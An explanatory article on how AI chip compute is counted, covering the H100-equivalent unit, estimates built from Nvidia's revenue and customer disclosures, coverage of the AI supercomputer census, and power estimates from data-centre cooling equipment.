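# Compute-tracking datasets for AI chips: how they are built, what they cover, and what they can say about national and corporate compute

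## What is counted, and in what unit

Compute-tracking datasets contain estimates of how many AI chips exist, who owns them, where they are and who uses them. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor sold or built for AI work in data centres. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common, while Google designs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips. These chips do many multiplications and additions in parallel, and training or running an AI model consists mostly of such arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes open data on AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. An H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, cost $34,000 at release.

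People count AI chips because computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to AI development. A developer with more of it can train larger models, try more experiments and serve more customers. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in the compute behind AI models to using more chips, 33% to training for longer and 27% to better chips. Governments also have an interest in chip counts. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and nobody can judge how well such controls work without some idea of how many chips China has.

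Few companies publish how many AI chips they make or sell. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but unit totals only occasionally, and according to Epoch AI, Google does not disclose how many TPUs it makes. Developers rarely reveal which chips they have. Analysts therefore work from indirect records, several of which accumulate as a chip moves from the factory to the company that uses it.

### From wafer to user

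An Nvidia B200, a chip of the Blackwell generation that Nvidia began shipping in late 2024, starts as part of a silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TSMC packages beside the processor in a process called CoWoS. The records at this stage are estimates of TSMC's wafer and packaging capacity and of the size of the HBM market, along with the inventories on Nvidia's balance sheet. An analyst can use them to work out how many chips the industry can make and which part runs short first. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, but only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers.

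Counts based on chip production run ahead of counts based on sales. To align the two, Epoch AI dates the use of a logic wafer to 12 weeks before the chip's sale, and the use of packaging and memory to 8 weeks before. At the end of the third quarter of 2025, some Blackwell chips were only partly built and had used logic wafers but no memory or packaging. Because chips are built in stages, each dataset has to choose the point at which a chip counts as existing.

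Most estimates count chips at the point of sale. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers a chip such as the B200, and its quarterly accounts show the total. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related services was $102.3 billion. Dividing the revenue from one type of chip by its average selling price gives the number sold. For TPUs, the useful accounts are those of Broadcom, the chip company that sells them to Google. These accounts are good evidence of how much a vendor delivered in a quarter but much weaker evidence of who received it, because, as Epoch AI points out, the immediate customer can be a firm that assembles servers. Weeks or months may also pass before the chips are used.

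Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble the chips into servers. Most B200s are installed in racks of 72, with one ordinary processor for every two AI chips. Buyers at this stage order machines, so anyone counting chips has to work out the number from each machine's configuration. The market-research firm Omdia sells server-market trackers that cover vendors' market shares and spending by cloud companies, telecoms operators and other enterprises. These trackers show which machines contain the chips and what types of customers buy them.

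If the rack then crosses a border, the importer files a customs declaration with a product code, a value and a country of origin. These declarations are the best routine evidence of which country the hardware entered, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) have compiled a monthly series of AI-related imports that starts in January 2022. However, the product codes are too broad to isolate AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chips and finds world imports of $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's compute revenue in nearly the same twelve months was $38.9 billion, and part of that hardware was imported under the separate code for servers, so most of the imports under the chip code must be something other than AI chips. Epoch AI's data index, *AI chips*, lists an import dataset, introduced in October 2026, that combines customs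 records with figures for domestic production.

In the data centre, the B200 becomes part of a cluster. Clusters are hard to hide because they need a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity, and their owners often publicise them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a dataset of such systems, collected one by one. Each record in a dataset of this kind gives the location and size of one installation. For instance, one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The records cannot give a total unless one knows the dataset's coverage, meaning the share of some stated whole that it contains. The whole might be all production, all clusters or all chips of one type, and a coverage percentage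 means little unless the whole is specified. Epoch's list of large data centres still contained only a minority of the world's AI compute in early 2026.

Finally, compute can be counted by the developer whose work runs on the chips, using disclosures of electrical power and reports of cloud bills. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have stated its capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures are the starting point for estimating how much compute a developer can devote to research, training and serving its customers.

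### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

If Microsoft buys a B200 chip, installs it in a data centre in Sweden and rents it to OpenAI, that chip belongs in five different counts.

| Quantity | Meaning | Entry for this chip |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | Chips delivered in a given period | Nvidia, in the quarter of delivery |
| Stock | All tracked chips delivered up to a date | World total, from that quarter on |
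| Ownership | The company that controls the chip | Microsoft |
| Location | The country in which the chip stands | Sweden |
| Use | The company that runs its work on the chip | OpenAI |

All five entries are correct, and most errors with compute data come from mistaking one for another. This chip is "American compute" by owner and by user, but not by location. Adding Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's to find their combined compute counts this chip twice.

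The difference between shipments and stock is the simplest of these, since stock is the running sum of shipments. Each record in Epoch AI's sales dataset covers the chips of one type that one designer shipped in one period. Chips that have since broken down or been scrapped remain in the sum. Epoch AI expects this to matter little because shipments have grown so fast. If the computing power shipped grows 2.5-fold a year, the last two years account for 84% of all computing power ever shipped, so chips old enough to retire make up only a small share. If growth slows, that share will rise and the omission will begin to matter.

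Epoch counts a chip as owned by the company that controls it, without applying strict legal criteria, even if outside investors hold part of the data centre. A chip that a cloud company rents out still counts as the cloud company's. There can also be another company between the owner and the user. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from neoclouds, which are newer and smaller cloud firms that concentrate on AI, and rents it out to its own customers. A parent company's total covers more than its AI laboratory's share. Google's chips serve Google DeepMind, Google's search and advertising products, and outside customers.

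Confino (2024), in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*, reported Omdia's estimate that Microsoft had bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and its relatives) that year, more than twice as many as the next largest customer. heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* added that it was unclear how many of the chips Microsoft would use itself and how many were for OpenAI, so the purchase figure does not show which of the two had more compute for training.

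A country's companies can also use chips located abroad. In the ownership data, "China" means companies based in mainland China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) makes clear that chips a Chinese firm rents in a foreign data centre do not count towards that category. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips also excludes them, because it covers only hardware physically moved into China, and a count of chips located in China would miss them too. Such rental is generally legal under American rules, subject to some restrictions.

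### The H100-equivalent

Even a plain count of chips needs a convention. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in late 2025 of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting the two slabs of silicon in each package separately; Epoch counts packages and gets 3 million. The larger problem is that chips differ greatly in power, so that a million of one kind may do several times the work of a million of another. The datasets therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e):

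H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"Dense" means that the rating excludes any speedup from skipping zeros, and "8-bit" is the precision of the numbers, a format now widely used to train and run models. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, its 16-bit rating is used instead. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, and Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, performs 0.66 times as many. One million TPUv7s therefore count as 2.3 million H100e, about 3.5 times the 660,000 or so for one million Trainium2s.

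A company's share of chips can differ from its share of computing capacity because chips have different performance ratings. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold roughly half of all tracked chips but over 66% of the computing capacity, so its average chip was rated at about twice the average of the others. The H100e is based on these ratings, and real performance can differ from them.

Power is the other common unit, because data centre operators and developers tend to state their capacity in megawatts. Converting megawatts to H100e depends on which chips draw the power. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and surrounding equipment, which gives about 690 H100e per megawatt. A Blackwell chip in its usual configuration needs about 2,090 watts but is worth 2.53 H100e, which gives about 1,210 per megawatt. A developer using Blackwell chips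 could therefore have about 75% more compute than one using H100s with the same electricity supply.

An H100e is a unit of computing speed. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is the rate at which a chip performs them. Training compute, the total used to train one model, is measured in FLOP. It equals the chips' combined rated speed multiplied by the training time and by the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. At full rated speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, and half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days. The size of the model that a fleet's user can train therefore depends on how long the run lasts and how much of the fleet is available for it, as well as on the size of the fleet.

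### How an estimate gets its range

Hardly any input to these calculations is known exactly, so estimates usually use a Monte Carlo model. One of the simplest examples is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at the end of 2024. Epoch infers from press reports of Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025 that the company was spending about $3.58 billion a year when 2024 ended. It assumes a price of $1.95 per H100e per hour. With 8,760 hours in a year, this gives $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e.

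The spending rate could be anywhere from about $2.7 billion to $4.5 billion, and the price from about $1.50 to $2.50. The program picks a random value for each, choosing likelier values more often, and divides the spending rate by the price. It repeats this thousands of times. The median answer is the central estimate, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, here 145,000 to 298,000 H100e.

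Pairing the lowest spending with the highest price, and the reverse, would have given a wider range, from about 124,000 to 338,000. The Monte Carlo interval is narrower because a single draw seldom combines these extremes, which is reasonable as long as the errors in the two inputs are largely unrelated. The interval also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, which Epoch AI (2026) acknowledges involve some guesswork, and it excludes any source of error that the model leaves out.

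Two companies' estimated ranges can overlap even when one certainly has more chips than the other. If company A has exactly 30% of all Nvidia chips and company B has exactly 25%, but the total could be anywhere from 8 to 12 million, then A has 2.4 to 3.6 million chips and B has 2 to 3 million. These ranges overlap, but A has more chips than B whatever the total is. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its ownership figures, in which uncertainty about Nvidia's total moves all the owners' estimates up and down together.

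### Who does the counting

Epoch AI is the main source of open data. It released its sales dataset on 8 January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026) and added datasets on owners, components, users and imports later that year. Anyone may reuse them with attribution, and much of the code is public, so a reader who doubts a price or a market share can change it and rerun the model.

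Commercial analysts started tracking chips earlier and have more data. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, sells a workbook, available only to institutional customers, with quarterly shipments and prices by chip model since 2021, the installed base of individual chip buyers, and forecasts to 2030. Omdia publishes headline numbers and sells the rest of its data. Its free release in August 2025 valued the GPUs and accelerators shipped in 2024 at $123 billion, but readers can't convert that into a chip count without the underlying prices.

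The open data depend partly on the closed data. Epoch relies heavily on the analysts' work that becomes public, often through the press, and says that its own figures are no substitute for the proprietary research. So when an open estimate agrees with an analyst's number, the first thing to check is whether that number was an input to the estimate.

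## Early estimates from Nvidia's revenue and customer disclosures, 2024

In 2024 there was no open dataset of AI chip sales or owners. To estimate how much compute Microsoft or Google had, an outsider could start from Nvidia's quarterly accounts, because Nvidia supplied most of the world's AI compute. Two attempts from late 2024 show how much outsiders could learn from those accounts. Their totals have since been superseded, but later estimates are based on much of the same reasoning.

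Josh You and David Owen of Epoch AI published the first of these estimates on 9 October 2024, under the title *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*. It covered the AI chips that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon owned in mid-2024.

### From revenue to 3 million chips

Nvidia earned $111.4 billion from its data-centre business in the ten quarters from February 2022 to July 2024. Some of that revenue came from networking equipment, which connects the chips. You and Owen estimated that chips made up 70–83% of the revenue in the first four quarters and 81–86% in the last six, or about $90 billion in total. Nvidia sold several models in this period, but for simplicity they treated every chip from the first four quarters as an A100, the H100's predecessor, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, and every later chip as an H100, at $20,000 to $40,000 each.

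The central estimate uses the midpoint of each range. Of the $96.4 billion from the last six quarters, about 83.5%, or $80.5 billion, was spent on chips. At $28,300 each, that comes to 2.84 million H100s. The $15 billion from the first four quarters adds about 930,000 A100s. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's rated speed, so these count as about 300,000 H100e. The total is 3.14 million H100e, which Epoch AI reported as roughly 3 million.

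Almost all the uncertainty in this total comes from the price, since Nvidia publishes its revenue and the range for networking is narrow. Revenue from the last six quarters would correspond to 4 million H100s at $20,000 a chip, but only 2 million at $40,000. Treating different models as one adds little error to the compute estimate if older chips are cheaper in proportion to their lower speed, because a dollar then buys the same amount of compute whatever the model. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia sold in China, didn't fit this pattern, but it was a small part of sales at the time.

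### Splitting the chips among the buyers

Nvidia did not name its buyers, but it said that large cloud providers accounted for 45% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2024, and its quarterly filing listed five anonymous customers that each made up around 10% of total revenue. You and Owen compared these statements with Bloomberg's data on large technology companies' spending on Nvidia products. They arrived at four ranges for a buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue: 12–25%, 7.5–15%, 6–12% and 5–12%. Epoch AI listed the ranges without company names, but its results can be reproduced by assigning them to Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon, in that order, and applying them to Nvidia's total revenue, including gaming.

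The middle of Microsoft's range is about 17% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data-centre products made up 82% of that revenue from February 2023 on, and a cloud company has little use for gaming cards, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue is about 21%. Multiplying 3.14 million H100e by that share gives about 660,000 H100e for Microsoft.

Voronoi, a data graphics site, reproduced that figure from Epoch AI's results, along with 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. Combining the ranges for share and price gives 90% intervals of about 410,000 to 1.07 million for Microsoft, 250,000 to 650,000 for Meta and 170,000 to 510,000 for Amazon. So the method could estimate a company's Nvidia fleet to within a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 either way.

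You and Owen estimated that Google had the most compute, at 1.24 million H100e, most of it not from Nvidia. Nvidia's accounts don't cover TPUs, so they used information from two semiconductor research firms. SemiAnalysis had reported in September 2024 that Google's data centres held "millions" of TPUs and drew over 1 gigawatt. If the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPUv4, one of the older versions, a gigawatt would support about 650,000 H100e, or one for every 1,540 watts. TechInsights had used the revenue of Broadcom and of memory suppliers to estimate how many TPUs Google had made. You and Owen matched those volumes to the release date of each TPU version, and combined the two sources in a Monte Carlo model.

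The figure of 650,000 is closer to a minimum than a best guess, since the fleet drew "over" a gigawatt and newer TPUs do more work per watt. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* accordingly reported "at least" 600,000. By the arithmetic used for Microsoft, Google's Nvidia chips come to about 320,000 H100e, which leaves about 920,000 for TPUs. Voronoi gives 320,000 as the number of TPUs, probably because someone swapped the Nvidia and TPU figures. Even with TPUs at 600,000, Google's total would have been above the central estimate for Microsoft, though still within its interval. Epoch AI claimed only that Google "probably" had the most compute of any company.

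### The customer at 19% of revenue

A second estimate, posted online in late 2024, was for the end of that year and made more use of Nvidia's regulatory filings. Its author found Epoch AI's figures only after finishing it.

American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. Nvidia's direct customers are mostly server makers, and the cloud companies that buy the finished servers are indirect customers. The four customers that the press reported in 2024 as accounting for 46% of Nvidia's revenue were direct customers, so the figure is very weak evidence of who ended up with the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a later example of the difference between direct and end customers. Companies based in Taiwan provided around 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, but Nvidia attributed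 76% of its data-centre revenue from them to end customers in the United States and Europe.

Nvidia also discloses large indirect customers. It estimates their shares of revenue from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and warns that the true figures may differ. In its report for fiscal 2024, which roughly matches calendar 2023, it attributed approximately 19% of total revenue, or about $11.6 billion, to one indirect customer.

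The author thought this was very likely Microsoft, which ran one of the largest public clouds, supplied OpenAI's compute and, unlike Google, had few chips of its own design. Microsoft also appeared to be the first to get Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. This evidence is circumstantial, but according to Epoch AI, The Information later reported that sources at Nvidia had named Microsoft as the biggest customer of 2024.

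The size of Microsoft's share was harder to accept. Nvidia mentioned no other indirect customer above 10% for that year, so Microsoft must have bought about twice as much as anyone else. Yet reports at the time said Microsoft and Meta each had 150,000 H100s at the end of 2023. The author concluded that either the second customer was at most half as big or some of the measurements were wrong, but did not determine which. In the first half of fiscal 2025, the largest indirect customer accounted for only 13%. If this was also Microsoft, its share over the eighteen months to July 2024 averages 16%, close to the middle of You and Owen's range.

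The author started from Meta's statement that it would have 600,000 H100e by the end of 2024. Based on the revenue shares, the author estimated that Microsoft had 25% to 50% more, or 750,000 to 900,000. The Google estimate was based on capital expenditure. Google seemed to be spending $4.5–7 billion a quarter on servers, of which perhaps $1.8 billion went to Nvidia and most of the rest to TPUs. Assuming that Google spent two dollars on TPUs for every dollar on Nvidia chips, and got equal compute per dollar from both, it would have had 1 to 1.5 million H100e. xAI had disclosed a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Amazon's own chips were the hardest to estimate, because the only number the author could find was 40,000 Trainium chips set aside for a free-credits programme. The author described the ranges as where a plausible best guess might fall and did not attempt to give confidence intervals.

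### How the figures compare with later data

Epoch AI's ownership estimates of April 2026 put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024 at 21%, Meta's at 11%, and Amazon's and Google's at 8% each. The same data put Nvidia's GPU sales at over 1 million in 2023 and about 2.8 million in 2024, or about 4 million in total. Multiplying each company's revenue share by this total gives a rough estimate of how many Nvidia chips it had at the end of 2024.

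Estimating Google's TPU stock at the end of 2024 takes more steps. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had tripled that year, so it was 6 to 7 million at the end of 2024. Subtracting Nvidia's 4 million leaves 2 to 3 million for all other designers. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs came to almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, a little under 60% of the non-Nvidia total. If the proportion was the same a year earlier, TPUs came to 1.2 to 1.7 million H100e.

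| Company | Mid-2024, You and Owen (H100e) | End of 2024, second estimate (H100e) | End of 2024, worked out from later data (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.24 million | 1–1.5 million | 1.5–2 million |
| Microsoft | 660,000 | 750,000–900,000 | 800,000–900,000 (Nvidia only) |
| Meta | 400,000 | 600,000 | 400,000–500,000 (Nvidia only) |

The early estimates rank the companies in the same order as the later shares, which all lie within You and Owen's ranges. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the later shares are averages of estimates by Bloomberg and Omdia, and both 2024 estimates also used Bloomberg's figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports significant uncertainty about most of the large buyers' shares before 2024, so the last column is itself an estimate.

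The second estimate's figure for Microsoft matches well partly by luck. By the later shares, Microsoft bought nearly twice as much from Nvidia as Meta did, so adding 25% to 50% to Meta's figure was too little. But Meta's 600,000 was probably too high a base for Nvidia chips alone, and the two errors cancelled out. That figure was a plan from January 2024 that Meta never confirmed meeting. The 600,000 may still have been about right for all of Meta's chips. Omdia's counts, as heise online reported them, include 173,000 AMD accelerators for Meta in 2024. If each is worth one H100, Meta's total comes to around 600,000.

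The second estimate was much further off for Nvidia's total output. Its author divided $110 billion of 2024 data-centre revenue by an assumed $25,000 per H100e and got about 4 million chips for that year alone, against 2.8 million in the later data. The author set aside lower estimates of 1.5 to 2 million H100s because they didn't fit the revenue. But the revenue also included sales of networking and other equipment, and on the later count Nvidia took in about $39,000 for each chip it sold. The company figures didn't depend on this total.

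Both estimates probably understated Google's compute. The second assumed that a dollar spent on TPUs bought as much compute as a dollar spent on Nvidia's chips, which its author acknowledged might be conservative. The change of unit cannot explain the gap, since the estimate by You and Owen compared chips by their 16-bit speed, and the later 8-bit definition counts a chip with no 8-bit mode for half as much.

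You and Owen also left out every chip that did not come from Nvidia or Google. Leaving out AMD was reasonable because its AI chip revenue was about 4% of Nvidia's. They had seen no public evidence that Amazon, Meta or Microsoft used their own chips on a large scale. But heise online soon reported that Amazon had 1.3 million in-house chips and Meta had around 1.5 million. These chips are slower than Nvidia's, so the counts overstate the missing compute, but the estimate of 290,000 H100e for Amazon clearly left out a good part of its fleet.

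Epoch AI's later method makes little use of the anonymous customers that Nvidia discloses under the 10% rule, since most are intermediaries. The threshold is also very high. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2024 was $30 billion, so a company could spend almost $3 billion in those three months without appearing in the filing. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, nearly as many as You and Owen had estimated for Amazon a few months earlier. CoreWeave disclosed its count in March 2025, when it filed for its stock-market listing.

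## Counting clusters and data centres one by one, 2025

Many buyers too small to appear in Nvidia's filings announce what they have built. Universities put out press releases about new machines, and cloud companies advertise their clusters to attract customers. Anyone who collects enough of these announcements can count chips one installation at a time.

Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors published *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in April 2025. The paper analyses data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI maintains the data as its GPU Clusters dataset.

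### Which systems the census includes

A system qualifies for the dataset if it contains chips suited to AI training and, when it starts running, has at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful known system. The threshold therefore rises every year. In March 2025 the most powerful known system was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 H100e to qualify. Until August 2024, fewer than 1,000 H100e had been enough.

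Pilz and colleagues count all the chips on one campus as one system. They rejected a single-building rule because fast networks can join several buildings, and a fixed-distance rule because they rarely knew a system's exact position. Ideally, they would have treated any group of chips that can train a model together as one system, but owners almost never publish the network details this would require. Because of the campus rule, the analysis leaves out the clusters of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023, since Amazon did not make clear whether each was on one campus. It also leaves out 30,000 H20s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owns.

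To find candidates, the team ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. They also searched country by country for each year. The searches produced over 20,000 web pages, and the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract system names and chip counts from them. Merging duplicates left about 2,500 candidates to check by hand. Two analysts who read Chinese searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. Other entries came from Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models and from the Top500, a list of the fastest supercomputers whose owners choose to submit them.

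Many sources did not give a chip count. The Top500 usually lists a machine's accelerator model and its total number of accelerator cores, so dividing that total by the number of cores per chip gives the chip count. The team tested this method on machines whose chip counts they already knew. When a company wrote only that its clusters had "more than 4,000" chips, the team estimated the number and recorded their reasoning. Some Chinese announcements gave a performance figure but no chip type, so the team entered that figure.

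The analysis uses 470 of the dataset's 825 entries. The team removed 99 that fell below the threshold or outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 whose existence was too uncertain, and 113 planned systems that were not yet finished. They treated an entry as a possible duplicate if they saw more than a 25% chance that it was one, so some of the 92 must be separate systems, and removing them all makes the totals too low. Leaving out the planned systems has the largest effect, because they would have contained another 920,000 H100s, more than all the systems already running in the dataset combined.

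### How the authors arrived at 10–20%

The team compared the census with outside estimates of how many chips of each type existed and how many each company had. The table below gives most of these comparisons. Its percentages are the third column divided by the second and sometimes differ slightly from the paper's, which are 20–37% for the H100 and H200.

| Group | Outside estimate | In the dataset | Coverage |
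|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, all owners | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| A100, all owners | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300, all owners | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 3% |
| H800 and A800 (made for China) | over 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% or less |
| H20 (made for China) | 1 million | none | 0% |
| Meta's H100s | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
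| CoreWeave's GPUs | 250,000 | 57,000 | 23% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance's Hopper chips | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent's Hopper chips | 230,000 | none | 0% |
| Amazon's H100s | 200,000 | none | 0% |
| Apple's H100s | 180,000 | none | 0% |

Across all chip types, the census contains 1.2 million of an estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million chips, or 9–12.5%. Across the eight companies, it contains 14–16%. For China, it contained between 10% and 20% of the country's total computing performance from 2020 to 2024, based on yearly estimates by the market-research firm IDC. The overall figure of 10–20% is a judgement based on these comparisons, and the outside estimates are rough. The Microsoft estimate, for instance, relies on the same 19% revenue share as the second estimate of 2024.

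Later data give some support to the figure. The American, Chinese and European Union entries add up to about 1 million H100e. The world's stock at the end of 2024 was probably 6 to 7 million, so coverage was about 15%.

The team also looked for the machines used for the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for 12. Three of the 12 were in the dataset only because the developer had described the hardware when it published the model, so they don't show that the search works. The dataset had no match for any of Anthropic's three models on the list.

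The hardware that is nearly absent belongs to owners who have little reason to publicise it. A cloud company that rents out H100s wants customers to know about them, whereas Google uses its TPUs in its own data centres and gains little by announcing each cluster. The chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta designed for themselves hardly appear. The paper's summary lists Amazon's coverage as 10%, but its detailed table includes none of the company's H100s. Chinese owners may also want to avoid attention from American regulators. The paper gives no coverage figure for government machines, but its authors expect coverage to be much higher than for companies because governments are more open about their projects.

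### Which findings survive the gaps

The best-known result is that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. The team fitted a trend to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful when they started running between 2019 and March 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7, because the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year.

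Low coverage has little effect on this growth rate because the estimate depends only on the very largest systems, which are the hardest to hide and the most tempting to announce. If the true leaders had always been twice as powerful as the known ones, the trend line would be higher but just as steep. The growth rate would be wrong only if that ratio had changed over time. If the census had included the true leaders in 2019 but only systems half as powerful as the true leaders by 2025, real growth would be about 2.85-fold a year and the doubling time would be eight months instead of nine.

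Training runs provide a partial check on the dataset's coverage. Over the whole period, the largest company-owned systems in the dataset had about ten times the performance that the largest reported training runs needed. If the census had been missing increasingly large clusters, some of those runs would probably have needed more performance than the known systems had. Coverage is less certain at the start of the series. Several systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend, and the team couldn't tell whether these were the largest machines until 2021 or whether the search had missed others.

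In the dataset, companies owned less than 40% of total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Companies' true share in 2025 was probably even higher, because the dataset probably covers a larger fraction of public machines than of private ones. The size of the shift is less certain. If the dataset covered half of all public compute and 15% of private compute in both years, companies' true share would have risen from about 69% to 95%, so they would already have held the majority in 2019.

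National shares are more fragile still. By 16-bit performance, the dataset gives the United States about 75% and China about 15%, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1. In H100e, the figures are 850,000 and 110,000, or nearly 8 to 1. The H100e credits a chip for its 8-bit mode, which much of the Chinese hardware apparently lacks. (The paper's text has the United States "almost 9 times" ahead, which fits neither pair of figures.)

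Unequal coverage can distort a comparison between countries more than the choice of unit does. If the census contained the same fraction of each country's compute, China would have 11% of the two countries' total in H100e. If it contained 20% of American compute and 10% of Chinese compute, the true totals would be 4.25 million and 1.1 million H100e, and China's share would be 21%. If the coverage rates were swapped, the totals would be 8.5 million and 550,000, and China's share would be 6%. The second case is too extreme, because the whole world probably had less than 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024. But both cases fall within the stated range of 10–20%, and China's share is more than three times as high in the first as in the second.

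Pilz and colleagues consider the country shares likely to be robust because their coverage of China matches their coverage overall. That comparison depends heavily on IDC's estimate of China's total, and they found no comparable total for any other country. The chips Nvidia made for China, and the fleets of ByteDance and Tencent, are almost missing from the census, partly because a comparison of chip counts can't include Chinese systems whose performance is known but whose chip type isn't. Outsiders also have trouble checking the Chinese entries because Pilz and colleagues withheld their search method and the identity of the systems. They did this because Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or turned into malware.

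Federal Reserve staff used a later version of the same data and gave a stronger warning. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* describes the Chinese figures as "lower-bound estimates" because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The staff also left China out of their chart of planned capacity.

National shares in the staff's monthly series can change quickly. China's share of the capacity in the data fell from 36% in March 2022 to 25% in May, even though its own total grew, because American capacity more than doubled. The totals also depend on the version of the data and the method used to add it up. The Federal Reserve figure for China at the end of 2024 is 349 quintillion operations per second, more than twice the 146 quintillion in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Newly found systems, different filters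 and different numerical precisions could all contribute to the gap.

The dataset gives a lower bound on China's total compute but not on its share, because it undercounts American compute too. If it misses a larger proportion of American compute than of Chinese compute, China's real share is smaller than the dataset shows. Estimates of national shares therefore need a different source. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate China's share of the compute delivered since 2022 at about 10%.

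### From cooling equipment to chips

The census also includes estimates of each system's power. The team multiplied a chip's rated power by the number of chips, by an allowance for the rest of the server equipment, and by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total power to the power of its computing equipment. For Colossus, this gives 700 watts × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10, or about 313 megawatts. Epoch AI has since lowered the server allowance from 2.03 to 1.82 on its *Estimation* page, and now gives a figure of 280 megawatts as a result.

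The same calculation also works in reverse. An analyst who can find out how much power a building's computers need can divide it by the power per chip to get the number of chips, even if the owner has announced nothing. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025), a dataset first published in November 2025, is based on this method. It mostly includes sites that started running in 2024 or later, or whose construction has begun. It defines a site more loosely than the earlier census did. The buildings should be less than about 10 kilometres apart and share an owner or operator, but they need not form a single network.

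Large AI data centres are easy to recognise from above. They produce so much heat that most have rows of fans on the roof or beside the building. They also have a line of backup generators and, nearly always, a substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the Epoch AI team searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the discovery by comparing the new buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

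The analysts then identify the type of cooling equipment and measure the units and their fans. Using the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

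One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion.

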